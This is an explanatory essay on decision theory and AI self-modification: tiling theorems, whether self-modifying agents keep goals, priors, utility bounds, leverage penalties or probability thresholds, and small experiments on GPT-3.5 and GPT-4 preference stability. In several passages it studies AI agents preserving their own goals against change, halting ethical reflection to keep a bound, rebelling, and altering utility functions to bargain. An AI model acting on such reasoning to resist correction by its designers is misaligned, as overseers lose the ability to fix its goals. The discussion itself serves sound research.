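The goal-preservation argument concerns a utility function, but the same question applies to an agent's whole design. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them isn't motivated to change them in its later versions, so they repeat over time like tiles across a floor. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) define this in terms of trust, where an earlier version of an agent trusts a later one if it wouldn't prefer to modify it when given the opportunity. Whether it trusts the later version can depend on which modifications are possible. The paper adds that a single property rarely tiles in isolation, because an argument that it will last usually relies on other properties of the agent, which must then last too.

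Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied tiling in 2013 for agents that act only when they can prove that an action meets some standard. Building a successor is also an action, so the agent has to prove that whatever the successor does will meet the standard. The obvious argument is that the successor acts only on proofs and that everything it proves is true. The agent can't use this argument for a successor that reasons exactly as it does, because by Löb's theorem a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic can't prove that everything it proves is true. Stuart Armstrong observed that this obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he didn't show that such agents tile.

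Demski and colleagues offer theorems, which they describe as mathematical sketches, for agents of this second sort. Their agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A standard example shows why updating can be a problem. A perfect predictor of the agent tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads.

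Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10, or $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying loses $10, so an agent that uses its updated probabilities refuses. If that agent could rewrite itself before the toss, it would turn itself into an agent that pays, so its decision theory doesn't tile. A UDT agent judges every choice by the probabilities it had at the start, so it pays without rewriting itself. It acts like a resolute agent but has no present preference to overcome.

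### What the tiling theorems assume

An agent that uses UDT 1.1, one of the two versions of UDT, chooses a complete policy all at once. The theorem for this version assumes only Policy Fairness, meaning that a policy's utility depends entirely on the agent's outward behaviour. For every policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it. The two are equally good under Policy Fairness, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

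Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision and never has to trust a later version of itself. They want a theorem that respects what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean Principle, the idea that an agent should be able to trust a successor whose specific choices it can't predict.

UDT 1.0 is more promising in this respect, because the agent chooses one action at a time and is uncertain about its other choices. But it may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory, then asks again, telling it that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If the agent thinks its other choice is red with probability *q*, pressing red is worth 5*q* dollars and pressing green is worth 10(1 − *q*). It presses red whenever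 *q* is above two-thirds, although two greens would pay twice as much as two reds. An agent with this problem has a reason to rewrite itself to follow UDT 1.1.

The simplest theorem for UDT 1.0 rules out such cases by adding an assumption called Policy Coordination. This assumption says that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in that policy must look at least as good to the agent as the action it would otherwise take. Demski and colleagues call this "bold and unjustifiable", since it amounts to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good. Their main theorem replaces both assumptions with five narrower ones.

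| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | A self-modifying action changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and the new response is not itself a self-modification. |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | Forcing a choice is worth exactly as much as behaving the same way outwardly and making that choice anyway. |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | The agent expects at least as much from relying on its own search for the best pair of choices as it would from knowing what that pair was. |
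| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that the choice that looks best by itself in the other situation also belongs to the best pair. |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it will choose by UDT 1.0, though it may not know which actions it will choose. |

Suppose the agent considers forcing itself to make a certain choice in another situation. By Fine-Grained Fairness, this is worth no more than making that choice freely, and so no more than the best pair of choices. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent expects to do just as well by relying on its own search for that pair. The last two assumptions imply that it will make the choice this search recommends, so it has nothing to gain by forcing itself. An alternative version of the theorem replaces the middle two assumptions, Faith in Joint Argmax and Action Coordination, with simpler ones. The agent must expect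 that maximizing a single choice will achieve the maximum, and that knowing one of its choices would never change which other choice is best.

Demski and colleagues admit that these conditions are demanding. They compare Faith in Joint Argmax to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* claims to relax this condition. It argues that an agent that misjudges the value of its own search by up to some amount can prefer a self-modification by at most the same amount, and that the average error shrinks towards zero if the agent keeps learning. Even if those proofs are correct, they rely on several further assumptions about what the agent learns and how its choices interact.

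In all these theorems, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, but it may be indifferent. So it has no reason to abandon UDT, but it might not insist on UDT in every successor. The theorems are also better as tests of a decision theory than as evidence about real agents. *Seeking Collaborators* recommends using tiling as a strict test that eliminates many theories that might otherwise look good, provided one agrees that a decision theory ought to endorse itself.

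### Features that don't correct themselves

A UDT agent needs a prior to judge its policies by, and the theorems don't specify which one. Demski calls this "a real cost of UDT" in *coherent care*, because rival theories need only the agent's current beliefs. The problem is worse for an agent with limited computing power. Before it has had time to think, its beliefs may be almost arbitrary, so the policy it chooses based on them may be arbitrary too.

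An agent won't necessarily replace a bad prior with a better one. Suppose an agent gives rain a 30 percent chance and considers building a successor that would give rain a 60 percent chance on the same evidence. The successor would pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, but the agent values that ticket at 30 cents. The agent therefore prefers a successor with its own prior, or with that prior updated on new evidence. For the same reason, an agent that started at 60 percent would reject a successor that started at 30 percent.

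Yudkowsky calls a feature of an agent a reflectively consistent degree of freedom if agents with different versions of it each want to keep their own. His main example is the utility function, since Gandhi and the paperclip maximizer each prefer to stay as they are. Priors are another example. Decision theories may be a third, because UDT seems to endorse itself, and so does the different theory that an agent would adopt if it started out judging options only by what they cause.

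These features differ from ordinary defects, such as being unable to understand general relativity or crashing at the sight of a dolphin picture. Ordinary defects hinder almost any goal, so a self-improving agent can be expected to remove them without special instructions. An agent that wants paperclips has no comparable reason to stop wanting them. Yudkowsky warns that a tendency to pay Pascal's mugger might also persist as an agent became more capable, because it could come from the agent's prior and not from a mistaken belief about the world.

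In a comment on the same page, Christiano agrees that these features won't fix themselves but disagrees about what to do. Designers could try to choose the right prior and decision theory in advance, or they could build a system that wants to defer to human judgement about them. He considers the second approach more promising because designers already need a way to make the system defer to human values, and he doubts that Pascal's mugging would cause trouble for such a system in the meantime. His proposal still depends on the system's desire to defer remaining stable.

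### When the agent makes small mistakes

No real agent optimizes perfectly, and small mistakes can matter a great deal when an agent rewrites itself. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studies the realistic agent from the earlier theorem when its actions can fall short of the best by up to a small amount ε. After *t* steps, the most the agent can lose from then on, measured by its original utility function, is the smaller of ε/γ^(*t*−1) and 1/(1 − γ).

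With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.01, the possible loss is 0.01 at the first step and grows by about 11 percent per step. By step 67 it reaches 10 units, which is everything the agent could have gained. This happens because the agent discounts future losses, so at the start, losing 10 units 66 steps later counts as less than 0.01. An agent that tolerates errors of that size may therefore accept a successor that behaves well for 66 steps and then abandons the original goal completely. With γ at 0.99, the total at stake is 100 units, and the possible loss takes about 918 steps to reach it.

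Errors in the agent's utility function or beliefs are less dangerous in this respect. When γ is 0.9, an agent that optimizes perfectly can lose at most 0.2 units if its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step, and about 1.65 if its beliefs are wrong by the same margin. These losses can be serious, but they don't grow over time, and self-modification doesn't make them worse. The agent still does what is best by its slightly mistaken standards, so it has no reason to accept a successor with different ones.

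These figures describe the worst case. Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would deteriorate like this, and their model assumes that the agent can make any change at any time and that nobody corrects it. The result still weakens the reassurance that the original theorem seemed to offer, because an agent with every reason to preserve its goals can lose them through errors that look negligible when it makes them.

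### Might an agent refuse to change at all?

Everitt's realistic agent knows what each modification will do. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, considers an AI without that knowledge. He argues that it would have the same reason to fear a more capable successor that people have to fear a more capable AI, since the successor might have different goals.

Copying an AI's training objective into its successor wouldn't be enough to preserve the AI's goals, because the AI may not have learned to want what its training rewarded. In one experiment Salib describes, developers rewarded an AI for opening chests, which required keys. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When later given twice as many keys as chests, the AI collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Similarly,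 an AI rewarded for making paperclips might come to value bending metal. If it trained a successor on the same rewards, the successor might discover that casting paperclips is faster and come to value casting instead. The first AI would regard that as a failure, no matter how many paperclips the successor made.

Whether an AI pauses its self-improvement depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognizing the danger of doing so, and passing its goals on to a successor. Salib goes through the six possible orders. If the AI recognizes the danger before it can pass on its goals, it pauses at some point. Otherwise, it improves itself without stopping. He thinks recognizing the danger is the easiest of the three and passing on goals the hardest, so he expects progress to level off for a time around human-level ability, at least if the decision is left to AIs.

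That condition matters because people can keep improving an AI regardless of what it wants. The argument also gives the AI only a temporary reason to keep its present features. An AI that avoids rewriting itself keeps all of them, including ones it would remove if it knew how to do so safely. Once it learned to control what its successors wanted, it could remove those.

### Tests on language models

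In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) tested whether two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, would choose to change inconsistent preferences. They used the deck-building card game Dominion. For each test, they drew six cards at random, described a state of the game and asked the model which card it preferred in each possible pair. They then looked for cycles, like the professor's preferences among her three contracts, and asked the model whether it would remove them.

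The researchers first checked that the models understood the game by asking 100 times about each of four pairs in which one card is strictly better. GPT-4 was always right. GPT-3.5-turbo was always right about three of the pairs and was right 89 times about the fourth. The main test used 50 random sets of cards and six versions of the prompt. Three versions asked the model whether to keep a cycle, and three asked whether to remove it. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo under every version. Unlike GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 always chose to remove the cycles it had.

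Lucassen and colleagues think this could mean that more capable models are approaching a stable set of preferences that still lets people correct them, or that the models are losing inconsistencies that had made them easier to correct. The researchers worry about a model that behaves well only because it has never examined its highest goals, and that would change those goals if it did.

A second experiment therefore tested how readily the models reconsidered a plan. The researchers told them to start solving quadratic equations by factoring, although factoring wouldn't work and they would need the quadratic formula. The researchers interrupted at intervals to ask whether a different approach would be better. GPT-4 became noticeably more likely to say yes shortly before it switched, which suggests that its behaviour roughly followed its own judgement about when to change course. GPT-3.5-turbo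 did not show this pattern.

Both experiments are weak evidence about self-modification. They compared only two models, and the researchers found that small changes in prompt wording could alter the answers considerably. The models also could not modify themselves. GPT-4 gave up a preference among playing cards when someone pointed out a contradiction in it, and doing so did not interfere with anything else it was trying to do. However, an agent deciding whether to drop a rule that governs all its choices would have to consider what it expected to lose.

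## Would a self-modifying agent keep a bound, a penalty or a threshold?

An agent that foresees the effects of rewriting itself would normally keep a bound on its utility, because it would use its current, bounded function to evaluate removing the bound. It would also keep a leverage penalty that is part of a fixed prior. But it would rewrite a threshold rule that ignores small probabilities in each decision separately, because it can foresee how much it would lose by following that rule. The published theorems directly support only the claim about the bound. The claims about the penalty and the threshold rely on general results about updating and planning, combined with worked examples.

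### A bound inside the goal

In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard proves that an agent can do as well as possible without modifying itself. His agent adopts a new policy only if it expects a strict gain by its present standards, so he concludes that it will not choose to change its utility function or how steeply it discounts the future. Everitt and colleagues' stronger theorem assumes a limit on total utility, so it fits an agent with bounded utility better than one with unbounded utility.

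An agent whose utility is *x*/(*K* + *x*), with *K* at 10¹⁰ lives, would reject a successor that values lives linearly if the world has few lives so far. That successor would give up one life for Pascal's 10⁻¹⁶ chance of 10¹⁸ lives. By the agent's own function, the life is worth about 10⁻¹⁰ and the chance at most 10⁻¹⁶, so the successor would give up about a million times what it got. A linear agent would reject a bounded successor because it would refuse the same trade, which the linear agent values at a net 99 lives. Each agent therefore keeps its own kind of utility function. A bound lasts where a designer has installed one, but an agent without a bound has no ordinary reason to add it.

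A hard cap on utility is less secure than a smooth bound. A commenter on *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, an essay by Kaj Sotala, describes an agent whose utility equals the number of lives saved, capped at 10 billion. Once the agent is certain that the total will stay above 10 billion whatever it does, it is indifferent to everything, so it has no reason to keep or remove the cap. The cap is then reflectively consistent but no longer reflectively stable. A smooth function such as *x*/(*K* + *x*) avoids this problem because the agent always prefers more lives to fewer.

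But a smooth function can become so flat that small errors matter. Tětek and colleagues showed that agents that optimize imperfectly may accept harmful modifications. In a very good world, a bounded agent may also overlook the loss of most good lives. Suppose 999*K* good lives exist, which gives it a utility of 0.999. If it overlooks utility losses of up to 0.01, it could accept a successor that gambles away nine-tenths of those lives, since the remaining 100*K* or so still give it a utility of about 0.990.

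### Caution about each choice

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes a related kind of goal. It suggests training AIs to treat resources as having diminishing marginal utility, so that they would choose $40 for certain over a coin flip for $100. An AI with bad goals might then prefer a good chance of modest payment to a small chance of a successful rebellion. A utility function with diminishing marginal utility need not be bounded (a logarithm rises ever more slowly but has no limit), but we can still ask whether a self-modifying agent would keep it.

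Whether the agent would keep its rule depends on whether the rule applies to each choice separately or to the agent's total. Suppose an agent is cautious about each choice separately and expects 1,000 offers, each a choice between $40 and a coin flip that pays $100 on heads. Taking the sure money every time would yield $40,000. A successor that always flips would get about $50,000, with less than a one-in-a-billion chance of getting under $40,000. Choosing a successor is a single choice, so the cautious agent would pick the one that flips. The same applies to an agent that bounds the gains and losses from each choice separately. An agent that applies one concave or bounded function to its total has no such reason to rewrite itself, because it already judges each flip by its effect on the total.

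In the online discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, a defender of the proposal is unsure whether training could make superintelligent AIs reliably risk-averse in situations far from their training. The stability theorems don't settle this, because they show that an agent keeps the utility function it has, which may differ from the one its designers intended.

### A bound as a patch

Some people would put a bound on an AI's utility function even though they don't think its goal should be bounded. Sotala thinks human utility functions are probably bounded, but he wouldn't want an AI to discount his well-being because a billion other people were already doing well. A commenter adds that if an AI could ever help an unimaginably large number of people, it should. A designer who agrees with them might still add a bound as a patch on a linear goal, to keep the AI from paying muggers.

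A program that caps the number of lives it counts has no reason to remove the cap if it also uses the capped total to compare possible successors. If it applies the cap only when choosing ordinary actions and compares successors by the uncapped, linear total, it will prefer a successor without the cap, because that successor would accept the mugger's offer and gain 99 lives in expectation.

In the first design, the agent judges its own future by a goal that never included the bound. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, take a similar view of an AI that tampers with the internal counter measuring its success. They argue that such an AI still has its original goal, and that its designers were wrong about what that goal was.

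Uncertainty about values can have the same effect as a patch. Suppose an agent weights two theories of value by how credible it finds them and adds them up, giving 0.999999 to the bounded function above and one in a million to a theory on which every life adds 10⁻¹⁰, without limit. A 10⁻¹⁶ chance of *N* lives is then worth at least *N* × 10⁻³² to it, while losing one life subtracts about 10⁻¹⁰. The agent will therefore give up one life for such a chance whenever *N* is above 10²². It has no bound to preserve, and it would want its successors to accept the same offers.

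The agent could instead act only on the theory it finds most credible. If that is the bounded theory, the agent keeps its bound for now, but it might change its mind after studying ethics further. A successor that came to believe the unbounded theory would, by the bounded theory's standards, waste lives on long shots. The agent therefore has a reason to stop studying ethics, which would preserve its bound but also any mistake in its first opinion.

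### Changing goals to bargain

An agent may also give up part of its goal because other agents will treat it better if it does. Miller and colleagues give three conditions that probably cover most such cases. The agent must expect that changing its utility function will lead to better results by the old one, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to observe at least part of its utility function.

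An agent may need to change its utility function rather than just act as if it had. Miller and colleagues give the example of a villain who can scan the agent's utility function and will destroy everything the agent values unless the function really changes. In a less dramatic case, two agents might have to divide $100 and get nothing if they disagree. An agent that would hate to receive less than $80 is likely to get $80 from an opponent who knows this, though two such agents would both get nothing.

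These incentives can lead an agent to change its goal without removing the bound. The agent that demands $80, for example, could keep the same upper limit on its utility function. An alliance is a greater danger to the bound. In one of Miller and colleagues' examples, an agent that wants paperclips and one that wants thumbtacks build trust by both adopting a utility function that gives half its weight to each goal. If the paperclip function is bounded and the thumbtack function isn't, the shared function is unbounded. The paperclip agent would have to weigh the benefits of the alliance against the low-probability gambles its successor would take for thumbtacks.

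An agent with an unbounded utility function might have a reason to change it. Miller and colleagues treat Pascal's mugging as blackmail and suggest that an AI might alter its utility function to become immune to it. For example, the AI could come to value revenge on muggers, or stop caring about the improbable harms they threaten.

Publicly changing into an agent that never pays works only if it deters people who could really carry out the threat. Suppose a mugger demands 100 paperclips and threatens to destroy 10²⁰, and the agent assigns a probability of 10⁻¹² to his having the power and the will to do it. Refusing would lose it 10⁸ paperclips in expectation, so it pays. By its original goal, the change would be an improvement only if fewer than one in a million of those with real power would carry out the threat anyway. If the threat were 10³⁰ paperclips, it would have to be fewer than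 one in 10¹⁶. The mugger can therefore defeat this defence by naming a larger number, just as he defeats ordinary scepticism.

A linear agent has even less reason to deter Bostrom's mugger, who makes a promise rather than a threat, because if nobody made such promises the agent would lose offers it considers excellent. It might make itself immune to threats to serve its present goal, but that goal gives it no such reason to become immune to promises.

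Miller and colleagues also describe how two acceptable changes can lead to a terrible result. After the paperclip and thumbtack agents form their alliance, a third agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips threatens them with war. Joining the third agent is worthwhile by the allies' shared function because the three could make so many more thumbtacks. The former paperclip agent then helps eliminate paperclips. It could have prevented this by making its first change conditional on never accepting a later change that was worse by its original function. A bounded agent could protect its bound the same way, but its allies would trust it less if it could easily undo what it had promised them.

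### A fixed penalty

An agent with a leverage penalty in its prior has much the same reason to keep that penalty as a bounded agent has to keep its bound. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved in 2006 that an agent expects conditionalizing to make its beliefs at least as accurate as any other way of updating would. The proof assumes a measure of accuracy that doesn't lead the agent to prefer other probabilities to its own before any evidence arrives. A similar argument applies to choices, because an agent expects a successor that shares its prior and utility function to make the best use of new evidence. It would reject a successor without the penalty because it would expect that successor to waste money on muggers.

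A commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* calls the leverage penalty "an intelligent kludge" and objects to building an AI on foundations known to be faulty. If the penalty is a separate step that changes the probabilities just before the agent acts, it can fail in the same way as a patch on the goal, because an agent that compared successors by its unpenalized probabilities would remove that step. The penalty is safe only if the agent uses the same penalized probabilities for everything.

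Even then, the agent may not trust its later estimates. Russell imagines that Pascal is equally likely to meet a mugger with a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest or one with a 10⁻²⁰ chance, and that Pascal can't tell them apart. The chance that the mugger he meets is honest is therefore about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, whatever Pascal guesses at the time. Each mugger promises just enough that, by Pascal's guess, the offer is worth 1.5 Utils, while his wallet is worth 1.

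| Pascal's guess at the meeting | Days promised | Value by his earlier probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 0.75 Utils |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 7,500 Utils |

Pascal should therefore plan to refuse muggers who seem relatively honest and pay those who seem especially dishonest. If he could rewrite himself, he would keep his prior and overrule his later guesses. Likewise, an agent that expected its successor to make such errors would want to correct the successor's estimates but keep the prior. It would keep Yudkowsky's super-update only if it already expected that update to correct a mistake.

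### When a successor applies the penalty again

The penalty is much less stable if each successor applies it afresh. Suppose that, according to some story, a control station can save 10¹² lives, and an agent initially gives the story a probability of 10⁻¹². The agent then finds evidence that favours the story by 10¹² to one, which makes the odds about even. Running the station would use resources that could otherwise save ten lives, but the expected benefit is now far larger than that, so the agent builds a successor to run it.

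The successor inherits the evidence and the even odds, but applies the leverage penalty again because it would be affecting 10¹² others. It now gives the story a probability of about 10⁻¹² and expects to save one life, so it leaves the station idle. The parent expected to save 500 billion lives, so it would prefer a successor that accepted its conclusion and didn't repeat the penalty. A single agent that applies the penalty at every decision has the same conflict with its later self, because even odds on Monday become 1 in 10¹² on Tuesday and 1 in 10²⁴ on Wednesday.

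A successor can also apply too small a penalty. Suppose instead that the story is about 1,000 stations, each able to save a billion lives, and that there is no evidence for the story yet. The parent counts all the lives at stake, but each successor counts only those at its own station.

| | Lives it counts | Probability it gives the story | Expected lives saved | Cost in lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
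| Parent, for all stations | 10¹² | 10⁻¹² | 1 | 500 |
| Each successor, for its own station | 10⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | 1 | 0.5 |

Every successor runs its station, and together they use up resources worth 500 lives. The parent expects them to save only one life, so it would not build successors that calculate the penalty this way.

A fixed prior removes both conflicts. It gives the story one starting probability, and learning "I operate station 7" has the same effect whether the parent works it out in advance or the successor does so on arrival. The parent would therefore pass on its prior and its evidence, without telling the successor to start again from its own position.

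A bound on utility can have the same problem if it depends on where the agent is. A commenter on Sotala's essay suggests weighting each person's happiness at each moment by a factor that falls exponentially with the length of the description the agent needs to identify that person and moment. "Me, now" is short, and "my wife, an hour from now" is only slightly longer, but most people in a vast population would need very long descriptions, so their happiness would get tiny weights. Since happiness at any moment is limited, suitable weights would also bound total utility.

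Suppose such an agent on Earth gives an hour of a neighbour's life a weight of 2⁻¹⁰ and an hour of a distant colonist's life a weight of 2⁻⁴⁰. It sends a successor to the colony. If the successor worked out its own weights, it would reverse these and give up nearly a billion happy hours on Earth for one in the colony. The original agent would prevent this by copying its weights into the successor, which would then run the colony mainly to benefit people on Earth.

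### A thousand small gambles

An agent with a case-by-case threshold has a stronger reason to rewrite itself, even if it never meets an exploiter. Suppose it ignores probabilities below 1 percent and expects to face 1,000 independent gambles, each of which costs 1 unit and has a 0.5 percent chance of paying 1,000.

| | One gamble | All 1,000 gambles |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 1 | 1,000 |
| Chance of a net gain | 0.5% | about 96% |
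| Chance of breaking even | 0 | about 3.3% |
| Chance of winning nothing | 99.5% | about 0.7% |
| Full expected gain | 4 | 4,000 |
| Value to the agent | −1 | about 3,940 |

The agent refuses each gamble on its own but wants the whole set, as with the recurring long shots it would accept if it planned early. Two wins are enough for a profit, and across the set even the chance of winning nothing is small enough for it to ignore.

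A decision about which rule to follow from now on covers all 1,000 gambles at once. Under its present rule, the agent therefore prefers a successor that accepts them, and it would pay up to about 3,940 units for the change. It would want to change its rule even if it expected only three such gambles, since the chance of winning at least one is about 1.5 percent. It would have no reason to change if a single draw decided all 1,000, because its chance of winning a million would then be only 0.5 percent.

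*Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* roughly estimates that not looking both ways adds a risk of about 8 in a million each time someone crosses a road. A threshold applied to each crossing would make looking seem pointless, but the total added risk from one crossing a day for 60 years is about 16 percent.

An agent that builds many successors faces this problem even if each of them makes only one choice. A commenter on Sotala's essay describes an "Inverse Lottery" with 10,000 tickets. Everyone who takes a ticket receives $1, except for one randomly chosen holder, who must pay $20,000. A successor that ignores a 1 in 10,000 chance will take a ticket. If 10,000 such successors each take one, together they are certain to lose $10,001. Their parent can foresee this, so it would not give them the threshold in that form.

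### Sotala's lifetime threshold

Sotala proposes a threshold that depends on how often an agent will face similar choices. He starts from the idea that maximizing expected utility makes sense because gains and losses average out over many choices. They don't average out when each choice involves a promise with a 10⁻²¹ probability of being kept. Someone who accepted one such deal every second for 60 years would accept about 1.9 billion deals, with only about a 2 in a trillion chance that any of the promises would be kept.

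He therefore suggests that an agent may ignore an event's probability if it would expect the event to happen less than once in all the deals of that kind it could make in its lifetime. In his example, an agent has 1,000 units of time and can repeat one of three actions.

| | Time per action | Expected utility each time | Chance of paying off | Expected payoffs in a lifetime | Value under Sotala's rule |
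|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 333 | 2,000 |
| B | 3 | Unimaginably large | 10⁻¹⁴ | about 3 × 10⁻¹² | 0 |
| C | 5 | 20 | 1/100 | 2 | 4,000 |

The agent chooses C. It would also accept the 1,000 gambles, because it expects to win five of them. To this extent, Sotala's rule repairs the case-by-case threshold.

But Sotala recognizes that a cutoff of one expected event is too high, since people who followed it would not wear seat belts. It also gives an agent another reason to rewrite itself. An agent offered only 150 gambles would expect 0.75 wins and refuse them all, despite a 53 percent chance of winning at least once and coming out at least 850 units ahead. Sotala would let the cutoff vary with the agent's attitude to risk, but he has no objective way to set it. If the cutoff were 0.01 expected events, his rule would be close to a 1 percent threshold applied to a whole life.

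The rule also changes over an agent's lifetime. In a reply to a critic, Sotala treats expected remaining lifetime as one of the facts that a rational choice depends on. An agent that started the 1,000 gambles with a cutoff of one would then stop after 801, because it would expect fewer than one win from the remaining 199. At the start, it would prefer to take them all, since the last 199 cost 199 units and return 995 on average. A self-modifying agent would therefore make its rule keep using the original 1,000 instead of the number of gambles remaining.

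The agent would also have to decide whose lifetime to count. Sotala asks whether the rule should apply to an individual, a species or something else, which matters in practice for an agent that can copy itself. If its copies would together meet 10¹⁷ muggers, each with an independent 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest, ten of them would keep their word on average. The original agent would want its copies to pay if it counted all their deals together, but a copy that counted only its own deals would refuse.

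Like simpler thresholds, Sotala's threshold depends on which risks the agent groups together, and it can make preferences change abruptly. Someone with 80 years to live ignores a terrible event that happens every 80.01 years on average, but devotes their whole life to preventing one that happens every 79.99 years. One commenter tried to smooth the transition and found that, for a large enough harm, this only moves the abrupt change, perhaps from once in 80 years to once in 8,000. He concluded that something like bounded utility was needed.

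Sotala isn't much concerned about incoherence. He suspects that an agent does better by watching for circular trades and similar exploits and making local repairs when it finds them. This might protect it from the exploiter with the X and Y contracts, but it wouldn't help with the 1,000 gambles, where the agent misses out on about 4,000 units without anyone exploiting it.

### What the rewritten agent would ignore

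An agent that abandons its case-by-case threshold does not necessarily become fanatical, because it uses its current rule to choose the replacement. Suppose it expects the same 1,000 gambles and also 100 muggers, each of whom asks for 1 unit and has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest.

| Successor | Value of the gambles | Value of the muggings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the threshold to each case | 0 | 0 | 0 |
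| Accepts the gambles but refuses the muggers | 3,940 | 0 | 3,940 |
| Maximizes expected value | 3,940 | −100 | 3,840 |

The chance that any of the 100 muggers is honest is about 10⁻¹⁴, still far below 1 percent, so the agent counts only what they would cost. It prefers the successor that accepts the gambles and refuses the muggers.

The agent could build this successor by fixing the threshold to its present probabilities. To decide whether a benefit is likely enough to count, the successor would then use the benefit's probability under the whole plan when the parent built the successor, not its current probability. With the X and Y contracts, it would keep Y after the 25 percent event, because the chance of winning through X was only 0.5 percent before the event.

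A successor of this kind would have no reason to rewrite itself again. Demski and colleagues' theorem for agents that choose a whole policy at once is about expected utility, but its proof needs only a ranking that treats policies with the same outward behaviour as equally good. A ranking that ignores small probabilities can also do this. Their theorems for agents that choose one action at a time are harder to extend to such rankings.

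The new rule does not solve the problem of when the agent evaluates its plan. It would still require the successor to accept a 49 percent chance of losing $1 million if the chance of that loss had looked negligible at the start. The parent agent would approve of this in advance, but the designer who installed the original threshold might not.

The parent also has no firm preference about situations it ignores altogether. If it has a 0.5 percent chance of ever meeting a mugger, then under the simplest form of discounting it treats even the cost of paying him as zero. It would therefore be indifferent between a successor that pays muggers and one that refuses. Its protection against rare muggers is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, so a later change made for some other reason could remove it.

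A designer who wants the original threshold to last could build it into the agent's goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that any policy is optimal for a utility function that is highest exactly when the latest action follows that policy. An agent with such a function would keep the case-by-case threshold and turn down all 1,000 gambles, because it would value only following the rule.

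## Does the safeguard work best in the utility function, the prior or the decision procedure?

The utility function is the safest of the three places for the safeguard. A bound on an agent's total utility doesn't change its beliefs and never makes it pay for something it could keep for free. A leverage penalty in the prior can distort beliefs that the agent needs for other purposes, and a threshold in the decision procedure makes the agent exploitable. But a bound and a penalty can lead to exactly the same choices until the agent gets strong evidence, and adding another safeguard to a bound can make the agent behave worse.

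### Why choices don't reveal the placement

An expected-utility maximizer multiplies probabilities by utilities, so its choices reveal only the products. *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* illustrates this with two billionaires, April and Autumn, who both switch their funding from malaria prevention to AI alignment research. April has come to think the research has a 10 percent chance of success, and she values success at 10 billion lives. Autumn still puts the chance at 0.001 percent, but moral arguments about the far future have persuaded her that success would be worth 100 trillion lives. Both now value the research at a billion lives, so they make the same donations.

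A utility bound and a leverage penalty can be just as hard to tell apart. Suppose a mugger promises to save 10³⁰ lives, and the probability that he will keep his promise is 10⁻¹² before any penalty. One agent caps utility at 1, the value of a single life. The other values lives linearly but divides the probability by 10³⁰. The table shows how each agent responds to evidence that the mugger is honest.

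| Evidence for the mugger | Bounded agent's probability | Value to it | Penalizing agent's probability | Value to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁴² | 10⁻¹² |
| 10⁹ to 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 10⁻³³ | 0.001 |
| 10¹² to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10⁻³⁰ | 1 |
| 10¹⁵ to 1 | 0.999 | about 1 | 10⁻²⁷ | 1,000 |

While both agents think the mugger is probably lying, new evidence multiplies both probabilities by about the same factor, and they value his offer equally. Their valuations diverge when the bounded agent is nearly convinced, because its probability can't rise above 1. With evidence of 10¹⁵ to one, the penalizing agent would give up almost a thousand lives for a promise it considers almost certainly false. The bounded agent is 99.9 percent sure that the promise is true, but wouldn't quite give up one life for it. A cap of one life is absurdly low, but a higher cap gives the same pattern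 if the penalty is weaker by the same factor.

A comment on the essay about April and Autumn describes the same effect at ordinary odds. A startup founder would rather believe in a 90 percent chance of $1 billion than a 10 percent chance of $9 billion. The expected profit is $900 million either way. If the founder then sees evidence that favours success by two to one, the 90 percent rises to about 95 percent and the 10 percent to about 18 percent. The expected profit becomes $947 million under the first belief and $1.64 billion under the second. A $1 billion payoff can't match the second figure, because that would take a 164 percent chance of success.

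A utility function can imitate the penalty exactly, but it has to divide the value of everything, including the agent's own wallet, by 10³⁰ in worlds where the mugger is honest. Once the agent has seen the evidence, the wallet matters only if he is lying, which has a probability of 0.1 percent, so the offer becomes a thousand times as attractive. People don't ordinarily think of bounded utility this way, since an honest mugger doesn't make money worthless. *Realism and representations in decision theory* argues that different combinations of beliefs and values can produce the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. *Probability is real and value is complex* finds similar "wiggle room" between probability and preference in Jeffrey–Bolker decision theory, which requires an agent to have preferences only in relation to its current beliefs.

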